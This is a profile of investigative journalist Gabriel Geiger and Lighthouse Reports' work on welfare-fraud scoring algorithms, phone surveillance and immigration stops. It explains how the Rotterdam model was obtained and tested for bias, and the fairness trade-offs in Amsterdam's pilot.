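# Gabriel Geiger, investigative journalist at Lighthouse Reports

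## From VICE Motherboard to Lighthouse Reports

Gabriel Geiger is an investigative reporter at Lighthouse Reports who specialises in surveillance and algorithmic accountability reporting. Algorithmic accountability reporting investigates how automated systems make or shape decisions about people, and whether those systems work and treat people fairly. According to his staff page, Lighthouse Reports' *Gabriel Geiger*, he began collaborating with the newsroom in 2021. He came to it from Motherboard, VICE's technology desk. His author page at openDemocracy, *Gabriel Geiger*, describes him as a weekly contributor there on tech, surveillance and labour in Europe.

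Lighthouse Reports is a nonprofit newsroom, founded in the Netherlands in 2019, that leads cross-border investigations and publishes them jointly with other media outlets. Private foundations supply 89 percent of its money, and it works only with donors who set no conditions that restrict its journalism.

Much of Geiger's reporting is about the systems governments use to decide whom to investigate. Many of these systems give each person a risk score, which ranks how likely they are to have broken a rule or made an error. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* describes how Rotterdam, whose algorithm Geiger's team later tested, scored everyone on welfare this way. A machine-learning model derives its ranking rule from training data, which here means past cases with recorded outcomes. If the officials who built up those cases looked mainly at one kind of person, the model can reproduce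 that pattern. Outsiders rarely get to see any of this, so reporters use public records requests, which are formal demands under freedom-of-information law for government documents, data or code.

### Labour and algorithms at Motherboard

As a weekly contributor to Motherboard, Geiger covered a range of subjects, most often labour. The outlet's list of his articles, Vice's *Gabriel Geiger*, includes stories on a strike call by Amazon workers in Germany, refugees enduring a heat wave in a Greek camp, Deliveroo's unpaid training for riders in spotting "modern slavery", and a German fish farm whose salmon may have been high on cocaine. He also followed a long dispute between the delivery company Gorillas and its riders. In one story, managers reportedly tried to lure riders away from a works council vote with free beer. Another covered a recorded Zoom meeting in which the chief executive blamed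 "external parties" for the protests. Geiger's *Gorillas Delivery App Fires Workers for Striking* (2021), published in October, reported the dismissal of dozens of riders after wildcat strikes in Berlin over pay and safety equipment. He began working with Lighthouse that same year, so the two jobs overlapped for a time.

Two articles from early 2021 are closest to his later work. In the first, *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm*, Geiger (2021) reported on January 5 that an Italian court had ruled against the way the food-delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders. Riders booked shifts in advance through the app, and failing to cancel one at least 24 hours before it began lowered a rider's "reliability index". Riders with a better index got first pick of the busy hours, so a rider could lose work for some time after one missed shift.

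The index lowered a rider's standing for an absence whatever the reason, including illness. The court held that this penalised people with legally legitimate reasons for not working, and it ordered Deliveroo to pay the claimants €50,000. The mechanism Geiger described does not require machine learning; a fixed rule that counts late cancellations would be enough. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), a university summary of the order, adds that the score had a second component, "participation". It names three local branches of the union CGIL as the parties that went to court, whereas Geiger wrote of a group of riders backed by CGIL.

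Valerio De Stefano, a labour law professor at KU Leuven, told Geiger that the case was a landmark because it established that a company can be liable for indirect discrimination by algorithm. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts some people at a greater disadvantage, whether or not the company intended it. Deliveroo replied that the judgment concerned a "historic" booking model that it no longer used anywhere. This did not address whether the model had discriminated. Vice could explain the algorithm without Geiger having to obtain it because the judge, Chiara Zompi, had described how it worked in an unusually detailed court order.

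### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Geiger had no such document for his next big algorithm story. Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (February 2021) covered the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*. The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, depending on their income. Geiger wrote that since 2013 the authorities had wrongly accused 26,000 families of defrauding this scheme. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

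The accusation was close to irreversible. Officials could treat a forgotten signature as fraud, and the family then had to repay all the childcare benefits it had ever received, which for some came to tens of thousands of euros. The newspaper Trouw had found that the authorities also marked accused parents as guilty of "intent / gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Families lost their housing and healthcare allowances too. Many filed for bankruptcy, some split up, and people of colour were hit disproportionately. Marlies van Eck, a researcher at Radboud University who had once worked for the national benefits department, described to Geiger a snowball effect in which a parent who misses two or three months of childcare payments may have to give up work and then can't pay other bills.

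Geiger described how the authorities used algorithms to draw up risk profiles of residents who were supposedly more likely to commit fraud. Automated systems then scanned applicants for matches, with little human oversight. A second nationality counted against an applicant. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had already concluded that using such variables made the algorithms inherently discriminatory. Van Eck added that cutting off a family had required extensive review in the days of paper files, and that algorithms now either made the decision or served as the review.

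Much of the damage described in the article came from what people did after the algorithm flagged a family, although the headline blames the algorithm. People set the repayment terms. According to Trouw, the tax office also assumed, without evidence, that 80 percent of the parents under investigation were guilty, a figure it borrowed from the Pareto principle (the rule of thumb that most effects come from a few causes). Geiger wrote that the false accusations were "partially due to" the algorithm, but he did not say how many of the 26,000 families it had flagged, so its share of the harm is unclear.

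He mainly blamed politics. He argued that anti-immigrant populism had made a hard line on benefits fraud respectable in nearly every party, and that the automated system put this into practice. The criminologist Marc Schuilenburg told him the affair belonged to a long Dutch tradition of security policy conducted in the language of war. Nadia Benaissa of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom argued that the people who build and use such a system are responsible, and that blaming the software is a "cowardly" way out for them. Geiger agreed that this was the crucial point. He ended by noting that the families were waiting for €30,000 each, and that Rutte was still running the government and expected to win the election in March. With so few safeguards in place, he wrote, the customary promise of "never again" meant little.

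### Records requests and the Pulitzer fellowship

Van Eck had also complained to Geiger that even researchers still could not see these algorithms. The article draws on official findings, Trouw's reporting and interviews, and does not test the system. At Lighthouse, Geiger's teams began asking governments for the material directly.

Geiger was a lead contributor to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation that started from the scandal. The team sent a records request to Utrecht, one of the country's more progressive cities, to find out whether it was using algorithms to predict welfare fraud. Utrecht answered that it had no city-wide system but did use one in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood on its northern edge. The documents showed that the national benefits, tax and employment agencies were also active there. With the Dutch investigative programme VPRO Argos,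 the team then found that the authorities had singled out dozens of poor neighbourhoods across the country in the same way.

This mattered because of SyRI ("system risk indication"), a Dutch programme that linked personal data from many agencies to look for likely fraudsters. A court had ruled in 2020 that it violated human rights law. The neighbourhood projects also pooled data on water and electricity use, vehicles, bank accounts, debts and relationships. LSI, a group of ministries and agencies, ran them under the Ministry of Social Affairs. The projects' lists of risk indicators included single mothers who had given birth while receiving benefits, and people whose partner lived in another country. Project plans mentioned a risk model that the benefits authorities used to pick out suspicious addresses. Lighthouse later confirmed that it was the same algorithm involved in the childcare scandal.

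In Zaandam, north of Amsterdam, the target was a single apartment building. A mother of three there said inspectors came in, told her to cooperate or risk losing her benefits, went through the family's laundry, checked the electricity meter and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

The team showed the documents to legal experts, who said the government had continued to use a slightly adapted SyRI. These experts included the coalition that had brought the original lawsuit, which is not neutral, but the indicator lists and project plans support the comparison fairly well. They don't show how accurate the risk model was or how often it flagged innocent households. Even so, Carola Schouten, the minister of social affairs, quickly announced an "external review" of LSI's working method. She wrote that although the state must tackle fraud, she wanted "an open and critical look at current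 practices".

The Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism, gave Geiger money and time for this kind of work. On June 1, 2022, it named him among the first ten AI Accountability Fellows, who were to spend eight months investigating the effects of AI where they lived (Pulitzer Center, 2022). His entry in the list of fellows covers the Netherlands, Spain, Germany, France and Denmark. The fellowship provides funding, mentorship, training and a group of peers.

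His project was about algorithms that predict welfare fraud. The team asked public bodies in the five countries for source code, data and technical documentation, which can show how a system works in general. It also helped citizens file requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to find out what data an organisation held on them and how it had processed that data. According to the Pulitzer Center, the systems processed intimate details such as mental health, language fluency, clothing and sexual relations, and the people affected did not know how their scores were calculated. The team collected enough material on one algorithm, Rotterdam's, to audit it for bias, and Lighthouse Reports (2023) published the result that March as *Suspicion Machines*.

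### Phone tracking, traffic stops and checkpoints

Geiger later investigated algorithms in Amsterdam, Kenya and Britain, but scoring algorithms are only part of his work at Lighthouse. His staff page also lists projects on a private jet that led to a spyware network, the insecurity of one-time login codes, and the social media of Russian oligarchs.

The largest of the surveillance projects is Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets*, which came out on October 14, 2025. It is about First Wap, a Jakarta-based company, and its phone-tracking software, Altamides. Phone networks still use an old protocol called SS7 to exchange messages with one another. Altamides exploits SS7 to get a phone's location from its network, using only the phone number.

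Mother Jones' *Exposing a Global Surveillance Empire* (2026) credits Geiger with discovering the archive behind the investigation. GIJN's *Investigating Location-Tracking Surveillance Systems* (2026) reports that he told a data journalism conference that year he had found it on the deep web, which search engines do not index, through an undocumented API (an interface programs use to exchange data). The archive held 1.5 million records and more than 14,000 phone numbers, with targets in over 160 countries, but no names. Reporters at Lighthouse and its partner paper trail media spent months working out who owned the numbers, partly by grouping targets whose movements connected them in time or place. More than 70 journalists from 14 outlets joined the investigation.

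They identified a former prime minister of Qatar, the founder of the military contractor Blackwater, and an Italian journalist who was tracked days after he published an exposé of corruption in the Vatican. They also found people of no political interest, including a woman whose stalker had tracked her this way for ten months. The archive is hard to reconcile with the surveillance industry's usual defence that only governments use its tools, and only against serious crime.

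A colleague of Geiger's then went undercover at ISS World, a surveillance trade fair in Prague that bars journalists. He posed as a businessman whose client, a mining company with an owner under sanctions, wanted to watch environmental protesters. First Wap's sales director told him that such deals went through Jakarta and that "we can find a way". The company later blamed this on "misunderstandings" and said its executives had been talking about technical feasibility. It denies any illegal activity, and says it does no tracking itself and does not know how clients use the product after installation. Geiger argued at the conference that reporters had concentrated on the best-known spyware makers and neglected smaller firms whose cheaper tools spread more easily.

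*License to Profile*, published on February 19, 2026, is about police work that involved hardly any algorithms. During one week in May 2025, the Tennessee Highway Patrol and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped more than 600 cars in Nashville. ICE reported 196 arrests and spoke of "the worst of the worst", but would not say whom it had arrested. Lighthouse Reports (2026) and five American partners set out to identify the people arrested.

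The team started with more than a million anonymised ICE records. A government press release had described a handful of the arrested men, and the team found each of them in the records by age, citizenship and criminal history. All had the same vague location tag. Between May 1 and May 13, 159 people had that tag, a count Lighthouse Reports considers more likely too high than too low. Only 40 of them, about a quarter, had a criminal record; the government had claimed 95. Two of the men in the press release had been arrested at parole or probation appointments. In one place in its summary, Lighthouse changes "no criminal record" to "had never committed a crime", which such records can't establish.

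The finding that officers appeared to profile Latino drivers rests on different evidence. About two thirds of the stops took place in areas where at least 15 percent of residents were Latino, but that is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't account for how many stops ordinary patrols make in the same streets. Video provides stronger evidence. In 13 of 137 filmed stops, troopers let drivers go without asking for a licence, apparently because they took these mostly white or Black drivers for citizens. One trooper remarked to an ICE agent about the people in a car, "They're definitely not English speakers." The footage covers only the first night of the operation. In March 2026, WKMS's *Tennessee Highway Patrol rejects ICE overtures after joint immigration enforcement operation* (2026) reported that the patrol's chief had told lawmakers cooperation with ICE was on hold, but did not explain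 at whose direction.

*Chokepoints*, the newest project on Geiger's staff page, measures and maps the effect of Israeli checkpoints on 3.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank. It seems to have been published between May 2026, when Lighthouse Reports' *Investigations Archive* (2026) did not yet list it among the latest investigations, and November 23, when Lighthouse Reports' *Google's Palestine Blindspot* (2026) referred back to it. The later investigation, which does not credit Geiger, reports more than 900 obstacles to movement in the territory.

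## How the team obtained and tested Rotterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, and from 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine-learning model to help decide whose claims to re-examine. *Suspicion Machines*, the investigation that came out of Geiger's fellowship project, is about this model. Geiger and his colleagues could run it themselves because they had the code, the finished model and the training data.

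### Two years of records requests

It took the team nearly two years to get all three. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Lighthouse Reports' summary of the investigation, says they sent more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries and pursued appeals in almost all of them. Authorities typically resist such requests by arguing that disclosure would encourage fraud or expose proprietary technology. The investigation centred on Rotterdam because it was the only one of the dozens of cities the team contacted that was willing to share its code. The findings don't show whether its algorithm was better or worse than those of the cities that refused.

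In its first release, which was voluntary, Rotterdam handed over the source code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations of the model and the handbook its data scientists used. This material led to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, a December 2021 story by Lighthouse Reports and VPRO Argos on which Geiger worked. The reporters managed only a partial audit, because the code was only for training a model. They could not calculate anyone's score without the finished model, and they could not rebuild it without the training data. The story reached parliament, and in the answers published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten* (2022), the interior minister declined to judge whether the algorithm was lawful and left that to the data protection authority and the courts.

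Rotterdam agreed to release the model file in autumn 2022, after months of sometimes contentious negotiation, when it faced possible court action under freedom-of-information law. It still refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent an HTML file, or web page, with charts of how each input was distributed. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* says the team looked at the code behind the charts and found the real data, row by row, for the people whose cases the city had used to train the model. The city later confirmed the leak, said that "this should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer.

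The rows held no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they held hundreds of details about each person, which could be enough for an acquaintance to recognise them. The team moved the file to a secure location, restricted access and consulted privacy experts and media freedom lawyers. It decided to use the data and delete it after publication, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law and on the public interest in a system that had selected thousands of people for investigation. Rotterdam asked the team to delete the data. Deletion protects the people in the file but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests on the original rows, so the team published its scripts and a synthetic dataset of artificial people who statistically resemble the real ones.

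The leaked rows were missing the label column, which recorded whether investigators had found "fraud" or "no fraud" in each case. The team also asked for outcome data, but the city refused.

Todd Feathers, a reporter at The Markup who was trying to learn about a US benefits-fraud algorithm, saw the Rotterdam case as a notable exception. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), he wrote that he usually does not even ask for code or training data, because American agencies and appeals bodies have held that such details of privately built systems can stay secret. Even in Rotterdam, the team obtained the last piece of material by accident.

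### How the model produced a score

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the algorithm, and the city took over development in 2018. The training data covered 12,707 people whom Rotterdam had already investigated, about half of whom had been labelled as breaking the rules. The label "fraud" covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes, so someone who had forgotten to report a small household change counted the same as someone who had hidden an income.

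The city used these cases to train a gradient boosting machine, a model made up of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts a person's file using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is your gender female?", and each answer determines the next question. Each tree in Rotterdam's model contained at most nine questions. The last answer leads to a "leaf" that holds a number.

One small tree predicts badly. In gradient boosting, the training procedure therefore fits the second tree to the errors that the first one leaves, the third to what is still wrong after two, and so on, in this case up to 500. To score a new person, the software runs the file through every tree, adds up the 500 numbers and rescales the total to a value between 0 and 1. If x is the file, t the number from each tree and s the rescaling, then:

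score(x) = s(t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t₅₀₀(x))

Because each answer changes the later questions, the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) gives the example of Pepita Ceelie, aged 61. The algorithm had picked her out in 2021, and investigators had found no wrongdoing. She typed her details into the team's reconstruction of the system. Changing "male" to "female" raised her score from just above 0.4 to 0.5123, and her final score was 0.643, which Rotterdam counted as high risk. Across the training set, the same change raised scores by less than 0.02 on average.

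The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. Pulitzer Center reports that 54 of them came from caseworkers' judgements. For comment fields, the model received a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not, so "shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would feed a risk score. Another input recorded a person's language as a number. Half the people in the data had the value 0, and the city did not know what that meant.

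Officials ranked everyone on welfare by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. They investigated only about 1,000 of these people in an average year, partly, it seems, because someone might not be investigated two years running. The algorithm selected up to a third of the people Rotterdam investigated; the city chose others at random or by theme, such as single men in one neighbourhood. City staff carried out the investigations and decided whether to cut anyone's benefits. Feathers is therefore wrong to say that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. A high score could still lead to a home visit in which investigators went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

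### Two tests of fairness

Rotterdam's code contained a script that checked whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The city said it had never run the script, although it had run similar tests. The team based its own tests on the same idea and kept the city's threshold.

The simpler test was for statistical parity, which holds when two groups have the same chance of a high-risk score:

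P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

P is a probability, d is 1 for a person above the high-risk threshold and 0 for anyone else, and G marks the group, for instance 1 for women and 0 for men. The team tested this by scoring the real rows and comparing the share of each group above the threshold. A gap may have nothing to do with gender itself. If the women in the data are younger than the men, and the model gives young people high scores, women will score higher for that reason alone.

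Controlled statistical parity removes such differences. It asks for equal chances among people who are alike in everything else, with C standing for those other characteristics:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Real data rarely contains a man and a woman who match on the other 314 inputs, so the team made two copies of the training data and listed everyone as a man in the first and as a woman in the second. It then scored both copies and compared each person's two scores.

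The threshold marks off a tenth of the data, so equal representation would put 10 people in 100 above it. When everyone in the data was treated as a man, about 9 in 100 were above it, or 0.90 times that share. When everyone was treated as a woman, about 11.3 in 100 were, or 1.13 times that share. The model was therefore about a quarter more likely to flag a woman than an otherwise identical man (1.13 / 0.90 ≈ 1.25).

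In the real data, women scored on average only 0.01 higher than men, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when the team changed gender alone. Other traits, possibly better Dutch, had lowered women's scores and hidden part of the penalty for being female. A city that compared only the real scores of men and women would have underestimated that penalty.

Copying data in this way can produce impossible profiles, such as a person recorded as having both no children and two children. To prevent this, the team found more than 130 rules linking one input to another and changed linked inputs together. Some unlikely combinations may have remained, such as a person over 60 with a very young child. The team also repeated the tests on the synthetic data, because a model can behave differently on the cases it was trained on. The results were mostly similar and also held at other thresholds.

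Neither kind of parity takes into account how often each group breaks the rules. If young people did commit more fraud, an accurate model would flag more of them and fail both tests. Without the labels, the team could not compare real fraud rates between groups or use fairness measures based on errors, such as how often the model flagged innocent women and innocent men. Even with the labels, these comparisons could have been skewed, because Rotterdam's past cases came partly from anonymous tips and from checks on particular groups. If tips uncover more fraud than random checks do, and more of the tips concern women, a model will link women with fraud even when men cheat just as much.

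### What raised a person's score

About 20 inputs concerned language. When the team set them all to poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people in the poor-Dutch copy. The most influential single input was the Dutch language requirement, which people on benefits must meet or risk having their benefits cut. With everything else equal, people who had not met it were more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had met it 720 days before.

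The model had no input for race, ethnicity or place of birth, so whether this is ethnic discrimination depends on how closely language tracks ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers it indirect discrimination on the basis of origin to select people as high-risk by language. Nationally, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51 percent of those on municipal benefits; Rotterdam would not give the team its own figure. Turkish speakers, however, were under-represented in the high-risk group, as were Dutch speakers, so although the tests are strong evidence of a penalty for poor Dutch, they don't establish one for every migrant group.

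Parenthood mattered less than it first seemed. In the real data, parents were over-represented above the threshold by a factor of almost 1.7. When the team made everyone the parent of one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the original gap must have come from things that tend to go with having children, such as a past long relationship.

Age had by far the strongest effect. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, more than five times the effect of gender, and younger people always scored higher. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. From so few examples, a model can learn a chance pattern and apply it to all young people. Young claimants may have broken the rules more often, but 52 cases are too few to establish that.

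The team also combined traits into profiles. For one comparison, it made two copies of the dataset, giving every row the traits of a migrant mother in one and a single Dutch man in the other. The model was more than five times as likely to flag the migrant mother. Over 26 percent of the rows in her copy crossed the threshold, and almost half did when the team used an estimate of the lower threshold that would have applied to the city's actual claimants.

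The factor of five is the gap between two extremes. The team built the profile from traits it already knew raised scores and compared it with one that had the opposite traits. The average gap between migrants and other residents must be smaller, but the comparison shows how modest penalties can add up.

The published story made the same point with places in the ranking. A typical 30-year-old man from Rotterdam ranked 16,815 out of 30,000, and anyone above 27,000 risked investigation. Changing the profile to a woman raised the rank by 4,542 places. Having two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267 and trouble paying bills 1,959, which together brought the rank above 27,000. These places are estimates, because the team did not have the scores of all 30,000 claimants and simulated them from the average and spread that Rotterdam had provided.

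Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025) that the city could have spotted the bias beforehand by comparing the model's list of inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy. The list included a mother's age at her first childbirth, her number of children and the length of her relationship, while hardly any input concerned what a claimant had done. Such a check is easier than an audit and needs no leaked data, but it could not have revealed that Turkish speakers scored low or that parenthood itself added so little.

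### How accurate the model was

In Rotterdam's internal evaluation, the model was 50 percent better than random selection at finding fraud. In a random sample of the city's claimants, about 21 percent had broken some rule. If that was the baseline, about 32 percent of the people the model selected would have broken one, and roughly two out of three investigations would have found nothing.

The city also shared the model's ROC curve, which plots the share of rule-breakers the model catches against the share of innocent people it wrongly flags at every possible threshold. Random selection gives a straight diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve rose only slightly above it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the team that the model was "essentially random guessing", though the city's own figure was slightly better than chance.

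The city had an argument for accepting a small improvement. According to Tweede Kamer, it told the minister that it could not check every claimant within a year or two, and that the model spared people with low scores an unnecessary investigation. But Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's independent audit office, had found that Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than the methods they replaced (*gekleurde technologie*).

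The training data also poorly matched the people the model later scored. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in the random sample, so scores in the team's tests ran higher than they would have among the city's claimants. Lighthouse expects the differences between groups to carry over, which is plausible, but the exact factors might change. Those factors also come from only one version of the model, used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, although 70 percent of the inputs stayed the same from the first version to the last.

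### Rotterdam's response

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It conceded that the model could never be entirely free of bias and that the model's language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It also pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands read and write poorly. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said it had given the reporters "maximum insight" partly to learn from them. Accenture said only that it had delivered a "startup model" and that its contract had ended in 2018.

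The city had been less frank two years earlier. In April 2021 the audit office warned that the algorithm might produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy as an input, and that claimants could not see how it had affected their selection. Rotterdam accepted all six of the office's recommendations. But Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021) records that the city also told the national government that an internal audit had found the risk of bias well considered, and that the inputs contained no legally protected characteristics such as nationality. The inputs did contain gender, which Dutch equal treatment law protects. That year the city councillor Richard Moti also insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

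Rotterdam suspended the system later in 2021, after changing the selection of inputs four times without getting rid of the bias. *Suspicion Machines* came out more than a year later, so it cannot have caused the suspension. In the abstract of their chapter, van Schie and colleagues credit Lighthouse with ending the algorithm in 2023, but a table in the same chapter lists it as in use only until 2021. Since the suspension, the city has selected people at random while it works on a replacement, which it says must be transparent, easy to explain and "without any appearance of bias". It would not share details of the new model with the team.

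After the algorithm was retired, an independent commission convened by the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit used the released material to judge when a city may profile welfare claimants. In its report, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the commission concluded that such profiling is acceptable under strict conditions, but that a model like Rotterdam's is too complex to explain to the people it selects. The commission would rule out gender, postcode, low literacy and number of children as inputs, but would allow age, which had the strongest effect in the team's tests.

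For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) trained new models on the team's synthetic data and compared how they scored 13 of the team's profiles. Some techniques narrowed the gaps in scores, but small changes to the inputs or their weighting could shift the bias considerably from one profile to another, so removing inputs may not be enough to eliminate it. Because Versluis had no fraud labels either, the thesis could not establish whether the fairer models were good at finding fraud.

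## Later investigations, from Amsterdam to Kenya and the British border

In Rotterdam the team had a working model but no outcomes to check it against. In later investigations, Lighthouse reporters obtained outcome data, a model built to be fair, a national household survey and a leaked government report. Geiger shares the byline on the Kenyan story. The methodologies for France, Sweden, Amsterdam and Britain credit no individual reporters, so they don't show which parts of that work were his.

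### France and Sweden

In France, Le Monde used freedom-of-information law to obtain source code for three models that the benefits agency CNAF had used since 2010 to score households for fraud. CNAF had blacked out most of the variable names in the newest one. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* explains that low income, disability benefits and divorce raised scores in the 2014–2020 version. It gives an average score of 0.66 for a person who worked while receiving disability benefits, above the approximate cut-off of 0.6, and 0.33 for a family with a stable income. CNAF replied that it used its variables "without discriminatory intent", and its director confirmed that it had never audited a model for bias.

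Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused nearly every request for three years, but its supervisory body released a 2017 dataset of 6,129 investigated parents. Of these, 1,047 had been chosen at random, which let Lighthouse Reports compare the model's choices with real error rates. Women in the random sample had made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. In Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, Anders Viseth, who oversees the algorithm, answers that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human makes the final decision.

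The Swedish agency stopped using the model in 2025, during an inspection by the data protection authority. It told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). CNAF published the code of its current model in January 2026. By then 25 organisations were asking France's highest administrative court to ban the algorithm, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, one of the plaintiffs.

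### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In early 2023 the team asked Amsterdam for code, data and documents on a model the city was still developing, and the city complied immediately. Lighthouse Reports says it understood why from the documentation, which showed how much work officials had put into making the model transparent and fair.

The model, called Smart Check, screened new welfare applications. It was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications to investigate, and to flag fewer applications, with a higher share having real problems. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review feature.

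Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 inputs, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model. The 15 included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label depended partly on subjective judgement, so the model may have picked up caseworkers' biases.

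Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the team designed tests for the city to run on the real outcomes. For each of eight demographic splits, the city returned the total number of people the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed over and wrongly passed over. This protected applicants' privacy better than the leaked file in Rotterdam had, but the reporters had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation. However, the city failed to reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some of its new figures differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain.

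### Which group did the model treat worse?

With outcomes, the team could use fairness measures based on errors. Take 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. At the rates Lighthouse Reports published for the city's original model, it would flag 346 of the Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 of the non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Four measures can be worked out from these counts:

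| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing wrong | 25.86% | 43.88% |

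The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake, but it treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three measures. The results differ because the two groups had different base rates. The published figures imply that about 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants had applications that warranted investigation. A larger share of the flags against non-Dutch people was therefore correct, even though non-Dutch people who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts.

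The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. Non-Dutch applicants were 29 percent worse off by the false positive share but 70 percent worse off by the false positive rate, because a smaller proportion of them had nothing wrong. Even if the city had made the shares equal, an innocent applicant from the group with the higher base rate would still have faced a greater risk of needless investigation.

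### Reweighting and the trade-off

To remove the bias, the city reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and less to non-Western applicants whose cases had. For cases that had not warranted investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and warranted investigations, so the model was less likely to learn to penalise inputs correlated with non-Western nationality.

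On the test data, the original model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Reweighting made the two false positive shares nearly the same, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants.

Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" and compares it to whack-a-mole, in which a gain on one definition of fairness always makes another worse. That goes too far. The known theorem follows from a short calculation. Let p be a group's base rate, c the share of real problems the model catches, and f the false discovery rate. The model then rightly flags a share p × c of the group. For every right flag there are f / (1 − f) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the people who have nothing wrong, 1 − p, gives:

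false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × c × f / (1 − f)

If two groups have different base rates, c, f and the false positive rate can't all be the same for both groups unless the model makes no wrong flags or catches nobody. This doesn't mean that making one measure more equal always makes another less equal.

A more accurate model could narrow all four gaps in the table at once. Suppose it flagged 470 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants, 47 of them wrongly, and 600 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 54 wrongly. With the same base rates, the false discovery rates would be 10 and 9 percent, and the false positive rates about 9 and 13.5 percent. The gaps in flagged share and false positive share would also shrink.

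But reweighting adds no information about applicants, and without better predictions Amsterdam's trade-off was to be expected. The simplest way to flag fewer innocent non-Dutch people is to flag fewer non-Dutch people overall, keeping only the strongest cases. Those flags are more often right, so the false discovery rate for non-Dutch people, which was already lower than for Dutch people, falls further. The flagged shares of the two groups would normally move closer together at the same time, so two measures of fairness can improve together even in this case. Lighthouse Reports had been more careful in its Swedish methodology, writing that two such measures are incompatible "under many conditions".

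### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city used the reweighted model on real applications from June to August 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

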